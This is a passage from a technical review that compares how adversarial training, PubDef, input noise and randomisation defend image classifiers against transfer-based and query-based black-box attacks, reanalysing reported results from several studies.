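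LGV, an attack that retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it, is an exception. *RobustBlack* found that this retraining reduced a robust surrogate's accuracy under AutoAttack to 0%, whereas the variants that GHOST made from the same network kept 51.54% on average. LGV gained little from a robust surrogate against robust targets because the surrogate has to be robust when the attacker builds the images. Fenaux and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where LGV with the median defended surrogate added 85.9 points to the error rate of undefended targets but only 6.4 points to that of defended ones.

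Keeping the adversarial training secret does little to solve this problem. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a type of surrogate, and the defender picks a type of target. On CIFAR-10, both sides do best by always choosing defended models. On ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 96% of the time, and the defender's is to use an undefended model about 12% of the time to remain unpredictable. Telling the attacker which type of model is in use lowers the defender's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

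### When the attack exceeds the training budget

*Defense That Attacks* reports much greater damage. The researchers trained 36 network architectures with free adversarial training and compared them with versions given standard training. They then used four small networks as surrogates for eight larger ones, in every combination of standard and adversarial training. The attack, MIG, follows gradients averaged over progressively brighter versions of the image. The table shows average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

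| Target | Clean images | Attacked, standard surrogate | Attacked, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial training | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from 32.9% to 48.1% when the attacker uses standard surrogates. When the attacker uses robust surrogates, accuracy is 13.2% for adversarially trained targets and 26.6% for undefended ones. At this budget, a defender who expects a transfer attack from robust surrogates would be better off without this adversarial training.

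However, the developers trained the networks on changes of up to 2/255 and attacked them with changes of up to 16/255, eight times as large. The networks were already weak well below 16/255. The adversarially trained DenseNet-121 had a clean accuracy of 63.5%, which fell to 33.3% under white-box PGD at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255. The transfer result is therefore weak evidence of how well adversarial training works against changes of up to 2/255.

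The researchers highlight the accuracy of 13.2% as evidence that adversarially trained models are particularly good at attacking one another. The figure is low partly because adversarially trained targets have lower clean accuracy. Robust surrogates reduced accuracy by about the same amount for both types of target, 51.7 percentage points for undefended networks and 51.2 for adversarially trained ones. The difference between surrogates is clearer, as standard surrogates reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16.2 points.

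The three studies agree about defended targets, even though the size of the effect varies.

| Study and attack | Defended targets | Budget | Effect with ordinary surrogate | Effect with robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBlack*, GHOST | Swin-L, ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, VNI-FGSM | 17 ImageNet models | 4/255 | 1.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, VNI-FGSM | 66 CIFAR-10 models | 8/255 | 3.4 points | 17.2 points |
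| *Defense That Attacks*, MIG | 8 ImageNet models | 16/255 | 16.2 points | 51.2 points |

*RobustBlack* measures the effect as the percentage of changed predictions, and the other two studies measure it as the loss of accuracy. At 4/255 on ImageNet, two independent groups got almost the same result with different models and attacks. The effect in the last row is much larger, but the budget was also much larger and the targets were trained to resist only small changes.

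The results differ for undefended targets. Robust surrogates produced much weaker attacks on them in *RobustBlack* and in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, but slightly stronger ones in *Defense That Attacks*. Differences in the strength of adversarial training probably explain this. Training at 2/255 produces a mildly robust surrogate, which may not use the most model-specific details but still shares many weaknesses with ordinary networks. *RobustBlack* deliberately used very robust surrogates and notes that earlier studies of mildly robust ones addressed a different case. The larger attack budget may also contribute, and no experiment in these studies separates the two effects.

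### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues designed a defence against only one type of transfer-based attacker. This attacker can use any public model for the task as a surrogate, but cannot train or fine-tune a network. The attacker can submit one or more finished images, but cannot run a query-based attack. The researchers argue that such attacks need few resources and that other security measures, such as query limits, do not stop them.

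The defence, PubDef, trains a network on clean images together with adversarial images built on a few public models. In symbols, the developer solves

min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), y) ],

where xᵢ is the image that the i-th combination of surrogate and attack produces from x, and πᵢ is the weight of that combination. The inner maximisation of adversarial training is gone. The images xᵢ do not depend on θ, so the developer can generate them all in advance. PubDef has this feature in common with ensemble adversarial training.

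The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sort them into four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, models adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and models trained to withstand natural image corruption such as blur. PubDef uses one model from each group on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it uses three, because the researchers could not find suitable public models for the ℓ2 group. Training on all 24 public models for CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

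Another option is to train a separate network for each of four surrogates and choose among the networks at random. If attacker and defender both used their best strategies, this defence would classify 73.0% of attacked images correctly. A single network trained against all four surrogates classified between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on the surrogate. A randomly chosen network often faces an attack it was not trained against.

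The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and each network's reported accuracy is its accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
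| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's ImageNet accuracy under attack was 62.3% with a simpler training loss that gives every attack equal weight.

The ImageNet comparison may be unfair to adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench, by Salman and colleagues, and the 24 public surrogates include a ResNet-50 from the same paper. If these are the same network, one of the 264 attacks was white-box, because it used the target's own parameters. The threat model formally excludes this, but the network's accuracy of 36.2% is close to the 34.96% that *RobustBlack* gives for Salman's ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has a similar overlap. The advantage of about 20 points on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, because the adversarially trained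 network isn't among the surrogates.

PubDef also depends on the defender anticipating the right types of surrogate. Leaving the ℓ2 group out of training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption group reduced it to 56.9%. Both figures are below the 68.8% for ordinary adversarial training, which did not need to anticipate the attacker's surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate, possibly with labels from the target, and get past the defence.

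PubDef by itself provides little protection against an attacker who can learn from the target's answers. After 1,000 queries per image, Square attack reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet the figures were 32.3% and 57.6%. White-box PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. Its training covers the directions in which public models produce adversarial examples, but a query-based attacker can search in all the others. PubDef therefore relies on input noise as a separate defence against queries. It is closer than ordinary adversarial training to the design Byun and colleagues had in mind, in which one layer defends against transfer attacks and the other against queries.

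### What adversarial training costs

#### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the eight large networks in *Defense That Attacks* by 14 percentage points on average, even with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The gap was smaller among the CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, where defended models averaged 87.7% and undefended ones 94.0%. Their ImageNet averages were 71.7% for defended models and 75.8% for undefended ones, but the two groups contained different sets of architectures. A service that receives few attacks could easily make more errors after adversarial training than before.

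*RobustBlack* argues that very large models and extensive data augmentation can now provide robustness without reducing clean accuracy. This may lessen this trade-off for developers with enough resources. The Swin-L network in its tests has 197 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the ResNet-50.

#### Computation

Multi-step adversarial training is slow because each update of the network requires several gradient steps on the images first. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Free adversarial training avoids much of this extra computation by using the same backward pass to update both the network and the perturbations.

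PubDef does much of its computation at the start. If one pass through the data with adversarial training takes time T, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that N passes with PubDef take 16T + 0.2NT. For 50 passes, this is 26T instead of 50T. The 200 passes they used on CIFAR-10 would take 56T instead of 200T. The developer can also reuse the generated images to train other networks.

#### Attacks in another norm

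The training formula offers no assurance outside the norm and budget that the developer chose. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limits the change in any pixel value to about 0.016, but an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels. The formula therefore covers all ℓ2 attacks only up to a length of about 0.016, while Byun and colleagues allow a length of 5.0 on ImageNet.

This is the worst case, and real networks usually do better. Sitawarin and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's observation that robustness in one norm carries over to others to some degree. But how much carries over has to be measured for each network, and robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm is not a measurement of robustness to an attacker who uses ℓ2.

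## What happens when noise is added to an adversarially trained model

Adversarial training makes query-based attacks harder, but the best ones still succeed often. Adding noise to the inputs of an adversarially trained network makes these attacks fail more often and lowers clean accuracy by only a few points. There is much less evidence for attackers who also use a surrogate model.

### Seven query-based attacks

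*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* measured the effect of adding Gaussian noise (σ = 0.05) to two adversarially trained networks, a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attacker could send 10,000 queries per image, tune the step size and average up to ten outputs for the same query. Six of the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and SimBA had an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. The table shows how often each attack failed, so higher figures are better for the defender.

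| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, with noise | ImageNet, adversarial training | ImageNet, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.7% | 84.2% | 72.4% | 86.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 86.2% | 92.3% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Bandit | 62.3% | 89.1% | 41.6% | 81.0% |
| SignHunter | 47.6% | 73.7% | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Square | 49.9% | 73.0% | 15.9% | 38.6% |
| SimBA | 63.5% | 91.2% | 65.1% | 95.3% |
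| ECO | 48.4% | 91.1% | 20.0% | 86.5% |
| Mean | 62.7% | 84.9% | 46.5% | 76.9% |

Every attack failed more often when noise was added to the adversarially trained model. The failure rate rose least for NES and ZO-signSGD, which adversarial training already stopped most of the time, and most for ECO on ImageNet, by 66.5 points. Square attack was the strongest against the combined defence on both datasets, and still succeeded on about three in five ImageNet images.

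These rates must exclude images the network misclassified before the attack, because SimBA failed on 95.3% of ImageNet images while the stacked network classifies only 58.15% of clean ones correctly. Multiplying clean accuracy by the failure rate gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack over all images. For Square attack on ImageNet, the estimates are about 22% for the stacked defence and 10% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10, they are about 64% and 45%, respectively.

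The attack budget partly explains the low ImageNet figures. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, about three times the 4/255 that *RobustBlack* and Fenaux et al. used to attack defended ImageNet networks.

Adversarially trained networks also tolerate noise well. At σ = 0.05, clean accuracy fell from 89.48% to 87.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.60% to 58.15% on ImageNet. In the tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the same noise lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 13 points. A defender who uses adversarial training can therefore add stronger noise than would be practical on an ordinary network.

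### Why the noise still works

Adversarial training makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. This shrinks the effects of the noise and of the attacker's step in the same proportion, so the ratio σ/μ stays the same and the attacker misreads about the same share of comparisons as before. However, the attacker now has to move the input farther to reach the decision boundary.

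A smoother network could also help the attacker. Its margin curves less, so the attacker can take longer steps before curvature makes the estimate inaccurate, and longer steps reduce σ/μ. The attackers in this test tuned their step lengths, so the failure rates already include any such advantage.

Multiplying the success rates against each defence alone gives a rough estimate of the rate to expect if the two defences acted independently. For noise alone at σ = 0.05, the closest comparison is a network fine-tuned on noisy images. On ImageNet, Square attack succeeded 85.4% of the time against that network and 84.1% of the time against adversarial training, which gives an expected rate of 72%. The actual rate against the combined defence was 61.4%. Across all seven attacks and both datasets, the combined defence did better than expected in eight cases and worse in six. These results show no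 general sign that the defences weaken each other against query-based attacks, although the comparison involves different networks.

The result says nothing about transfer-based attacks, which the researchers left out of the study.

#### Learning the noise during training

Parametric noise injection (PNI) also combines noise with adversarial training, but it adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer, and the network learns how much noise to use during training. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the seven attacks failed against PNI 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 84.9% for the adversarially trained network with input noise. Clean accuracy was 87.20% for PNI and 87.40% for the network with input noise. Learning the amount of noise during training therefore brought no visible advantage over adding noise after training.

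Byun and colleagues ran four decision-based attacks against PNI on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10,000 queries. Mean attack success was 18.7%, compared with 19.5% against an ordinary network with input noise at σ = 0.01. PNI's 18.7% includes images that it misclassifies without an attack, since its clean accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 90.57% for the noisy ordinary network. Against attackers who see only labels, small input noise alone may give most of the protection that combining it with adversarial training can give.

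### Noise in the hidden layers

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the network's hidden layers and leave the image alone. They show that for a score-based attack, the probability of a wrong step rises with

(σ/μ) · ‖∇ₕℓ‖ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in hidden layer h, and the two gradients measure how steeply the margin responds to changes in that layer and in the image. For noise on the image itself, the fraction is 1. A defender can therefore mislead the attacker more often by choosing a layer to which the margin is very sensitive, though noise in such a layer may also do more harm to clean accuracy.

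Nguyen and colleagues compared hidden noise with input noise at similar losses of clean accuracy. On a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, where each kind of noise lowered clean accuracy by two to three points, accuracy after 10,000 queries of the Square attack was 22.2% with hidden noise and 17.8% with input noise. On a ResNet-50, the two were about equally good.

They also tested hidden noise on an adversarially trained ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image. The table shows accuracy under attack.

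| Attack | Adversarial training | Hidden noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 32.5% | 37.6% | 77.8% |
| NES | 67.6% | 44.1% | 80.6% |
| SignHunter | 31.7% | 41.7% | 67.0% |

Under the Square attack, the combination kept more accuracy than the two defences' separate figures added together. Another group saw the same pattern with input noise, which is a different kind of noise.

However, the limit of 1,000 queries makes the defence look stronger than it is, and the attacker in this test did not average answers. Nguyen and colleagues did test averaging on an ordinary ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. When Square attack repeated each query ten times and had ten times as many queries, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 21.1% with hidden noise and from 52.9% to 13.3% with input noise. The adversarially trained network's accuracy would probably fall too, though by less. Nguyen and colleagues leave transfer-based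 attacks to future work.

### How the Subspace attack works

The experiment behind the claim about all black-box attacks uses a hybrid attack. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) first tested whether a score-based attacker needs to search every dimension of the image space, one for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but a bandit attack confined to 2,000 random directions failed about as often as one that could use the whole space. Increasing the number of directions beyond about 500 barely changed the results.

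Attacks using random directions still took many queries, so they tried the gradients of other networks instead. As Liu and colleagues had found, these gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another, and no single one matches the target's gradient well. But a few of them together captured more of the target's gradient than the same number of random directions, and attacks that used only these gradients failed less often.

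The attacker keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random and switch off a random part of it. Compute the gradient u of its loss at the current image.
2. Form two candidate directions, g + τu and g − τu, where τ is a small constant, and scale each to length 1.
3. Send two queries to the target, one with the image moved a short distance δ along each candidate.
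4. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by τδ, and add that multiple of u to g. If the first candidate raised the target's loss more, g moves towards u. Otherwise it moves away.
5. Change every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of g, and clip the image to the perturbation budget.

The attacker takes a direction from the surrogate's gradient and uses the target's two outputs to decide whether to follow it, reverse it or largely ignore it. The attacker can get many different gradients from only a few surrogates by switching off parts of them. Yan and colleagues also tried adding random directions to the surrogates' gradients, but this did not help much.

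On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack needed a median of 96 queries to fool an Inception-v3 network and failed on 1.1% of images, while Bandit-TD needed 222 and failed on 4.2%. Yan and colleagues also got good results with weak surrogates, trained on a small dataset that shared no images with the target's training set. This weakens the argument that transfer is impractical because attackers can't obtain the target's training data.

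#### What noise does to it

The attacker computes u on their own machine, so the defender's noise cannot alter it. The noise affects only the comparison in step 4, and it disturbs that comparison less than in an ordinary score-based attack, because a step along u changes the target's loss more than a step in a random direction does.

The change in the loss depends on the cosine between the step and the target's gradient. For a random direction in an ImageNet-sized image, the cosine is typically about 0.003. If the surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.05 with the target's, to take an illustrative value, a step of the same size would change the loss about 17 times as much. To make the comparison equally unreliable, the defender would have to raise σ from 0.01 to about 0.17, which would ruin clean accuracy. A surrogate can therefore help even when its gradient looks almost unrelated to the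 target's.

### The test behind the claim

Byun and colleagues ran the attack on 250 ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly, with up to 20,000 queries per image. Their surrogates were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 that Yan and colleagues supplied. The adversarially trained target was also a ResNet-50.

The first two columns of figures in the table give the reported attack success rates, which include images misclassified before the attack as successes. The third gives the share of images that were already misclassified. The last covers only the images that each defended network classified correctly before the attack.

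| Defence | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Misclassified before the attack | Success on the rest, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 64.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 61.2% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 61% |
| Random resizing and padding | 73.2% | 74.0% | 4.8% | 73% |
| Adversarial training | 71.6% | 81.6% | 26.0% | 75% |
| Adversarial training, σ = 0.001 | 62.0% | 63.2% | 26.0% | 50% |
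| Adversarial training, σ = 0.01 | 40.8% | 42.4% | 26.0% | 22% |

#### Noise alone

With noise at σ = 0.01 and no adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 153 of the 250 images within 5,000 queries and on no others in the next 15,000. This suggests that the model's answers had stopped guiding the attacker, since otherwise the attack should have succeeded on some of the remaining images.

The attack's remaining success therefore probably came mostly from the surrogates' directions. The attack succeeded early if those directions suited the target well enough, and otherwise the noisy answers could not correct them. The results with weaker noise fit this explanation. At σ = 0.001, success rose from 64.4% to 68.4% over the same range, so the answers still carried a little information. Submitting images built only on the two surrogates would have tested the explanation directly, but Byun and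 colleagues did not run that comparison.

The same noise held the six purely query-based attacks on ImageNet to a much lower mean success rate of 10.0%. Those attacks had an ℓ2 budget, whereas the Subspace attack had an ℓ∞ budget because its developers had published settings only for that norm. The choice of norm may explain part of the difference in success rates.

#### Both defences together

The stacked defence lowered the reported success rate to 42.4%. The network misclassified 65 of the 250 images before the attack, which accounts for 26 of the 42.4 points. The attack made it misclassify another 41. Byun and colleagues report this as 16.4% of all 250 images, but the attack could succeed only on the 185 that the network had classified correctly, and its success rate on those was 22%.

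Combining the two defences still works much better than using either alone. Noise alone left an attack success rate of 61%, and adversarial training alone left 75%. If the two had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 46%, roughly twice the actual figure.

The query counts help to explain why the combination works so well against this attacker. Against adversarial training alone, the attack fooled another 25 images between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so the attacker was making good use of the target's answers. Adding noise at σ = 0.01 cut this to four. Adversarial training also made the surrogates' directions less useful, because both surrogates were ordinary networks, which share fewer weaknesses with an adversarially trained target. A step along a poorly matched direction changes the target's loss less, so the noise hides the change more easily.

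This happens only if the noise is large enough. At σ = 0.001, the stacked defence still misclassified half of the images that it had previously classified correctly.

#### What the 26 points do to the other comparisons

The same correction makes adversarial training look better against the six query-based attacks. At 20,000 queries, their mean success rate was 36.7% against the adversarially trained network and 10.0% against noise at σ = 0.01. If those tests used the same 250 photographs, 26 of the 36.7 points came from images the network misclassified before any attack. On the images each network initially classified correctly, mean success would be about 14% against adversarial training and 9% against noise. SimBA's reported 27.6% against adversarial training would fall to about 2%, or four images out of 185.

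Users would still see those ordinary mistakes. The test somewhat overstates how common they are, because Byun and colleagues kept only photographs that the undefended network classified correctly. This excluded any image that only the adversarially trained network classifies correctly, so the 26 points exceed the 18-point loss of accuracy on the whole validation set.

#### How far the result extends

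The mismatch between training and attack made the test harder for the defender. The network was adversarially trained to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 3, but the attack used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that allows an ℓ2 change of up to 19.4, more than six times the training budget. A network trained for the ℓ∞ norm might have done better.

Other features of the test helped the defender, and they matter more for the claim. Both surrogates were ordinary networks, not adversarially trained ones. *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of adversarially trained targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones. A robust surrogate would therefore give the attacker better directions, and the changes in the target's output along them would be easier to distinguish from the noise. The interaction that made the stacked defence so effective in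 this test would then favour the attacker. Byun and colleagues report no test with robust surrogates.

They also report no averaging for this attack, although they tested averaging with other attacks. An attacker who averages repeated answers could recover some of the information the noise hides, and a well-aligned surrogate would reduce the number of repetitions needed. If the surrogate makes the true difference between two answers 17 times as large, averaging needs about 300 times fewer repetitions for the same accuracy, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

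The sample is also small. With 41 successes in 185 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 28%, which is narrow enough to show that the stacked defence beat its two components against this attack. But the result covers only one attack with one pair of surrogates, and Byun and colleagues did not test a purely transfer-based attack on the stacked defence.

### Random resizing and padding in the 2017 competition

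An earlier competition tested a randomised, adversarially trained model against transfer-based attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers ran every attack on the same photographs, then ran every defence on all the resulting images. Attackers could not query a defence while building their images. The final round used 5,000 photographs that the organisers had kept secret.

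Xie, Zhang and colleagues' competition entry, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), used an Inception-ResNet-v2 network trained with ensemble adversarial training. Before classifying each image, they enlarged it to a random size and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger black background. This randomness differs from Gaussian noise, but the entry is close to what Byun and colleagues recommend, since ensemble adversarial training is one of the transfer defences they suggest combining with noise.

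The score was the share of all adversarial images that a defence classified correctly. The randomised entry scored 0.924 and came second among 107 teams. The same adversarially trained network without randomisation scored 0.773 and came 56th. Randomisation appears to have removed two-thirds of the errors under transfer, far more than the evidence on small noise would suggest.

#### The attacks it faced

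*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that 91 of the 156 attacks aimed for any wrong label and 65 for a particular one. The organisers set the maximum change to any pixel at between 4 and 16 steps on the 255-step scale.

Many attackers could build their images on the same network that the randomised entry used. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that its developers released the network after the first round, which let other participants launch white-box attacks on it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning team's attacks, lists this network among the eight that the team used to build its untargeted images. Three of the other seven were also adversarially trained.

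The unrandomised network therefore faced some attacks built with its own parameters, which lowered its score to 0.773. Randomisation kept these attacks from matching Xie and colleagues' entry exactly. This helps a defender whose network is public, but Byun and colleagues assume that the parameters stay secret. If the attackers had not had the network, its score without randomisation would probably have been higher and the gap smaller.

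The other experiments by Xie and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They attacked the adversarially trained network directly, then gave the resulting images to the same network with random resizing and padding added. A second attacker knew about the randomisation and built images to fool 21 of its possible patterns at once. The table shows accuracy on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

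| Attack | No randomisation | Randomised, attacker unaware | Randomised, attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 84.4% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 90.2% | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 0.9% | 98.8% | 86.1% |

DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so their images often end up just past it, where a small shift can bring them back. The gains of almost 100 points depend on using these attacks. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect with noise added to the weights, which worked well until the attacker pushed the image further past the boundary.

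The FGSM results are hard to interpret, although they appear to show modest gains for an already robust network. Without randomisation, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 10/255. A larger budget should make an attack stronger, so the attack was probably following an unreliable gradient, which is a known risk of training on single-step attacks.

#### Averaging over 30 patterns

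The competition entry also differed from the unrandomised network in ways that have little to do with misleading an attacker. To increase accuracy, Xie and colleagues averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns for each image, flipped the image horizontally in about half of them, and narrowed the range of sizes.

Averaging a network's predictions over many versions of an image can correct mistakes even when the randomness itself offers no protection, because a perturbation has to fool the network on most of the versions. A fair comparison would have averaged the unrandomised network's predictions over a fixed set of 30 resized and flipped copies. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the 15-point gap comes from randomness and how much from averaging.

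An input-noise defence returns a single noisy answer, so the score of 0.924 does not apply to it. The design that did well in the competition averages 30 passes through the network for every image. This averaging would give a query-based attacker steadier answers, removing much of what makes input noise useful against queries.

#### A high average can hide a weak spot

The competition score averages over all 156 attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. The winning defence removed perturbations with a trained denoiser and averaged the outputs of four networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this defence did very well on average, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The randomised entry could have similar weaknesses despite its score of 0.924.

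#### Later transfer-based attacks

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DIM, an attack that applies the same transformation at each step. The paper tested the attack on reproductions of top defence entries from the competition and on the official baselines, using the competition's budgets. The new attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won in 2017. The averages include an undefended network, which probably raises both figures.

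*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced the gradient smoothing that TI-FGSM uses. Blurring one gradient with a fixed kernel approximates building a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Random padding also shifts the image, so a perturbation that still works after shifts should be more likely to work against this defence.

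Combined with random resizing and padding, the method fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average, though the rate for any one defence could be well above or below that. The researchers built the adversarial images on four normally trained networks and did not need an adversarially trained surrogate. The result shows how quickly a defence's resistance to transfer attacks can weaken when attackers adapt.

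Multi-step adversarial training has held up better against attacks of this kind. In *RobustBlack*'s tests, the translation-invariant attack from an ordinary surrogate succeeded only 15.6% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the surrogates and test procedures differ, but the size of the gap suggests that protection against transfer depends much more on the network's training than on whether the defence randomises the input.

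## Whether the combination covers every black-box attack

Each test of input noise combined with adversarial training covers one attack or one family of attacks. To claim that the combination protects against all black-box attacks, a defender has to assume that attackers have no other source of information, that the two defences don't undermine each other, and that an attacker who prepares for both does no better than the attackers in the tests.

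### Other sources of information

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final submission, how much each answer reveals, the amount and quality of the attacker's data, and whether pretrained models are available. Most attackers use data and pretrained models to obtain a surrogate, so the scheme largely reduces to two resources, the target's answers and surrogate models. Javeri and colleagues (2026) still divide black-box attacks into transfer-based and query-based.

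An attacker with neither source has to guess, and guessing rarely works within a small perturbation budget. Random noise at σ = 0.01 changed only 2.1% of labels on clean CIFAR-10 images. The premise is therefore plausible for small changes to a given image, but other cases are harder.

#### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. An attacker usually computes it on a surrogate, so it is a transfer attack and doesn't need a third source of information. It is also fairly weak. At 4/255, the universal attack in *RobustBlack* succeeded on 8.9% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and 1.0% against an adversarially trained one.

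Input noise may do little against an attacker choosing between universal patterns. The attacker can add each pattern to 1,000 different images, submit each image once and count the model's mistakes. Counting across many images averages out the defender's noise, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat a query. No known experiment tests this on a stacked defence.

#### Changes outside the training budget

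Adversarial training can lose its effect against perturbations just larger than the budget used in training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites a result by Madry and colleagues in which a model trained at a budget of 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4.

Many simple changes are far outside any budget in these experiments. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by adding 0.1 to every pixel value is an ℓ∞ change of about 25/255 and an ℓ2 change of 39, nearly eight times the ℓ2 limit that Byun and colleagues set. Blur, fog and rotation can also produce large changes, and an attacker can apply them without a surrogate or the target's outputs. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* cites work in which training on Gaussian noise gave the best results of its time against common corruptions, but the defence Byun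 and colleagues propose adds noise only at inference.

An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. The stacked ImageNet network with noise at σ = 0.05 classifies 58.15% of clean images correctly. If its mistakes on different photographs are independent, an attacker who submits ordinary photographs needs 2.4 attempts on average to get a wrong answer. This could help an attacker who has many photographs of the same object, but not one who has to disguise a particular picture.

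#### Changes to what the picture shows

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small change leaves the correct class the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* examines small changes to images that alter the correct class while the model's prediction stays the same. Every robust model it compared did much worse on these images than an undefended ResNet-18, and models trained to withstand larger changes were more vulnerable. The predictions of one model with a certified defence matched the labels that people gave the altered images only 63% of the time.

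Adversarial training can cause this failure because it trains the network to ignore every change within the budget, including changes that alter the picture's meaning. These images fall outside Byun and colleagues' definition, so they don't directly contradict the claim, but they show that it depends on a budget small enough to preserve that meaning.

#### Attacks during training

An attacker may also be able to influence the target before deployment, for example by slipping altered images into its training data. This doesn't require seeing the parameters, and neither layer of the stacked defence addresses it. Suya and colleagues note that attackers may combine this with attacks at prediction time and that the combination can be extremely potent, but they leave it out of their classification.

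The premise about sources is therefore reasonable only for prediction-time attacks that make small changes to the input, as measured by a norm that the adversarial training covers. The phrase "all types of black-box attacks" includes a much broader range of attacks than these.

### Whether the layers weaken each other

A network that tolerates noise well might also give an attacker more reliable answers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that random changes to the input protect a model less as it becomes invariant to them. A fully invariant model gives the same output with or without the random change, so the defence has no effect.

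#### The argument from invariance

They prove a version of this for a simple problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1 depending on its class. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². The developer can then move the decision boundary to match the shifted inputs and also take a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input.

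The table uses their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, shown in the last column.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
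| Noise, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

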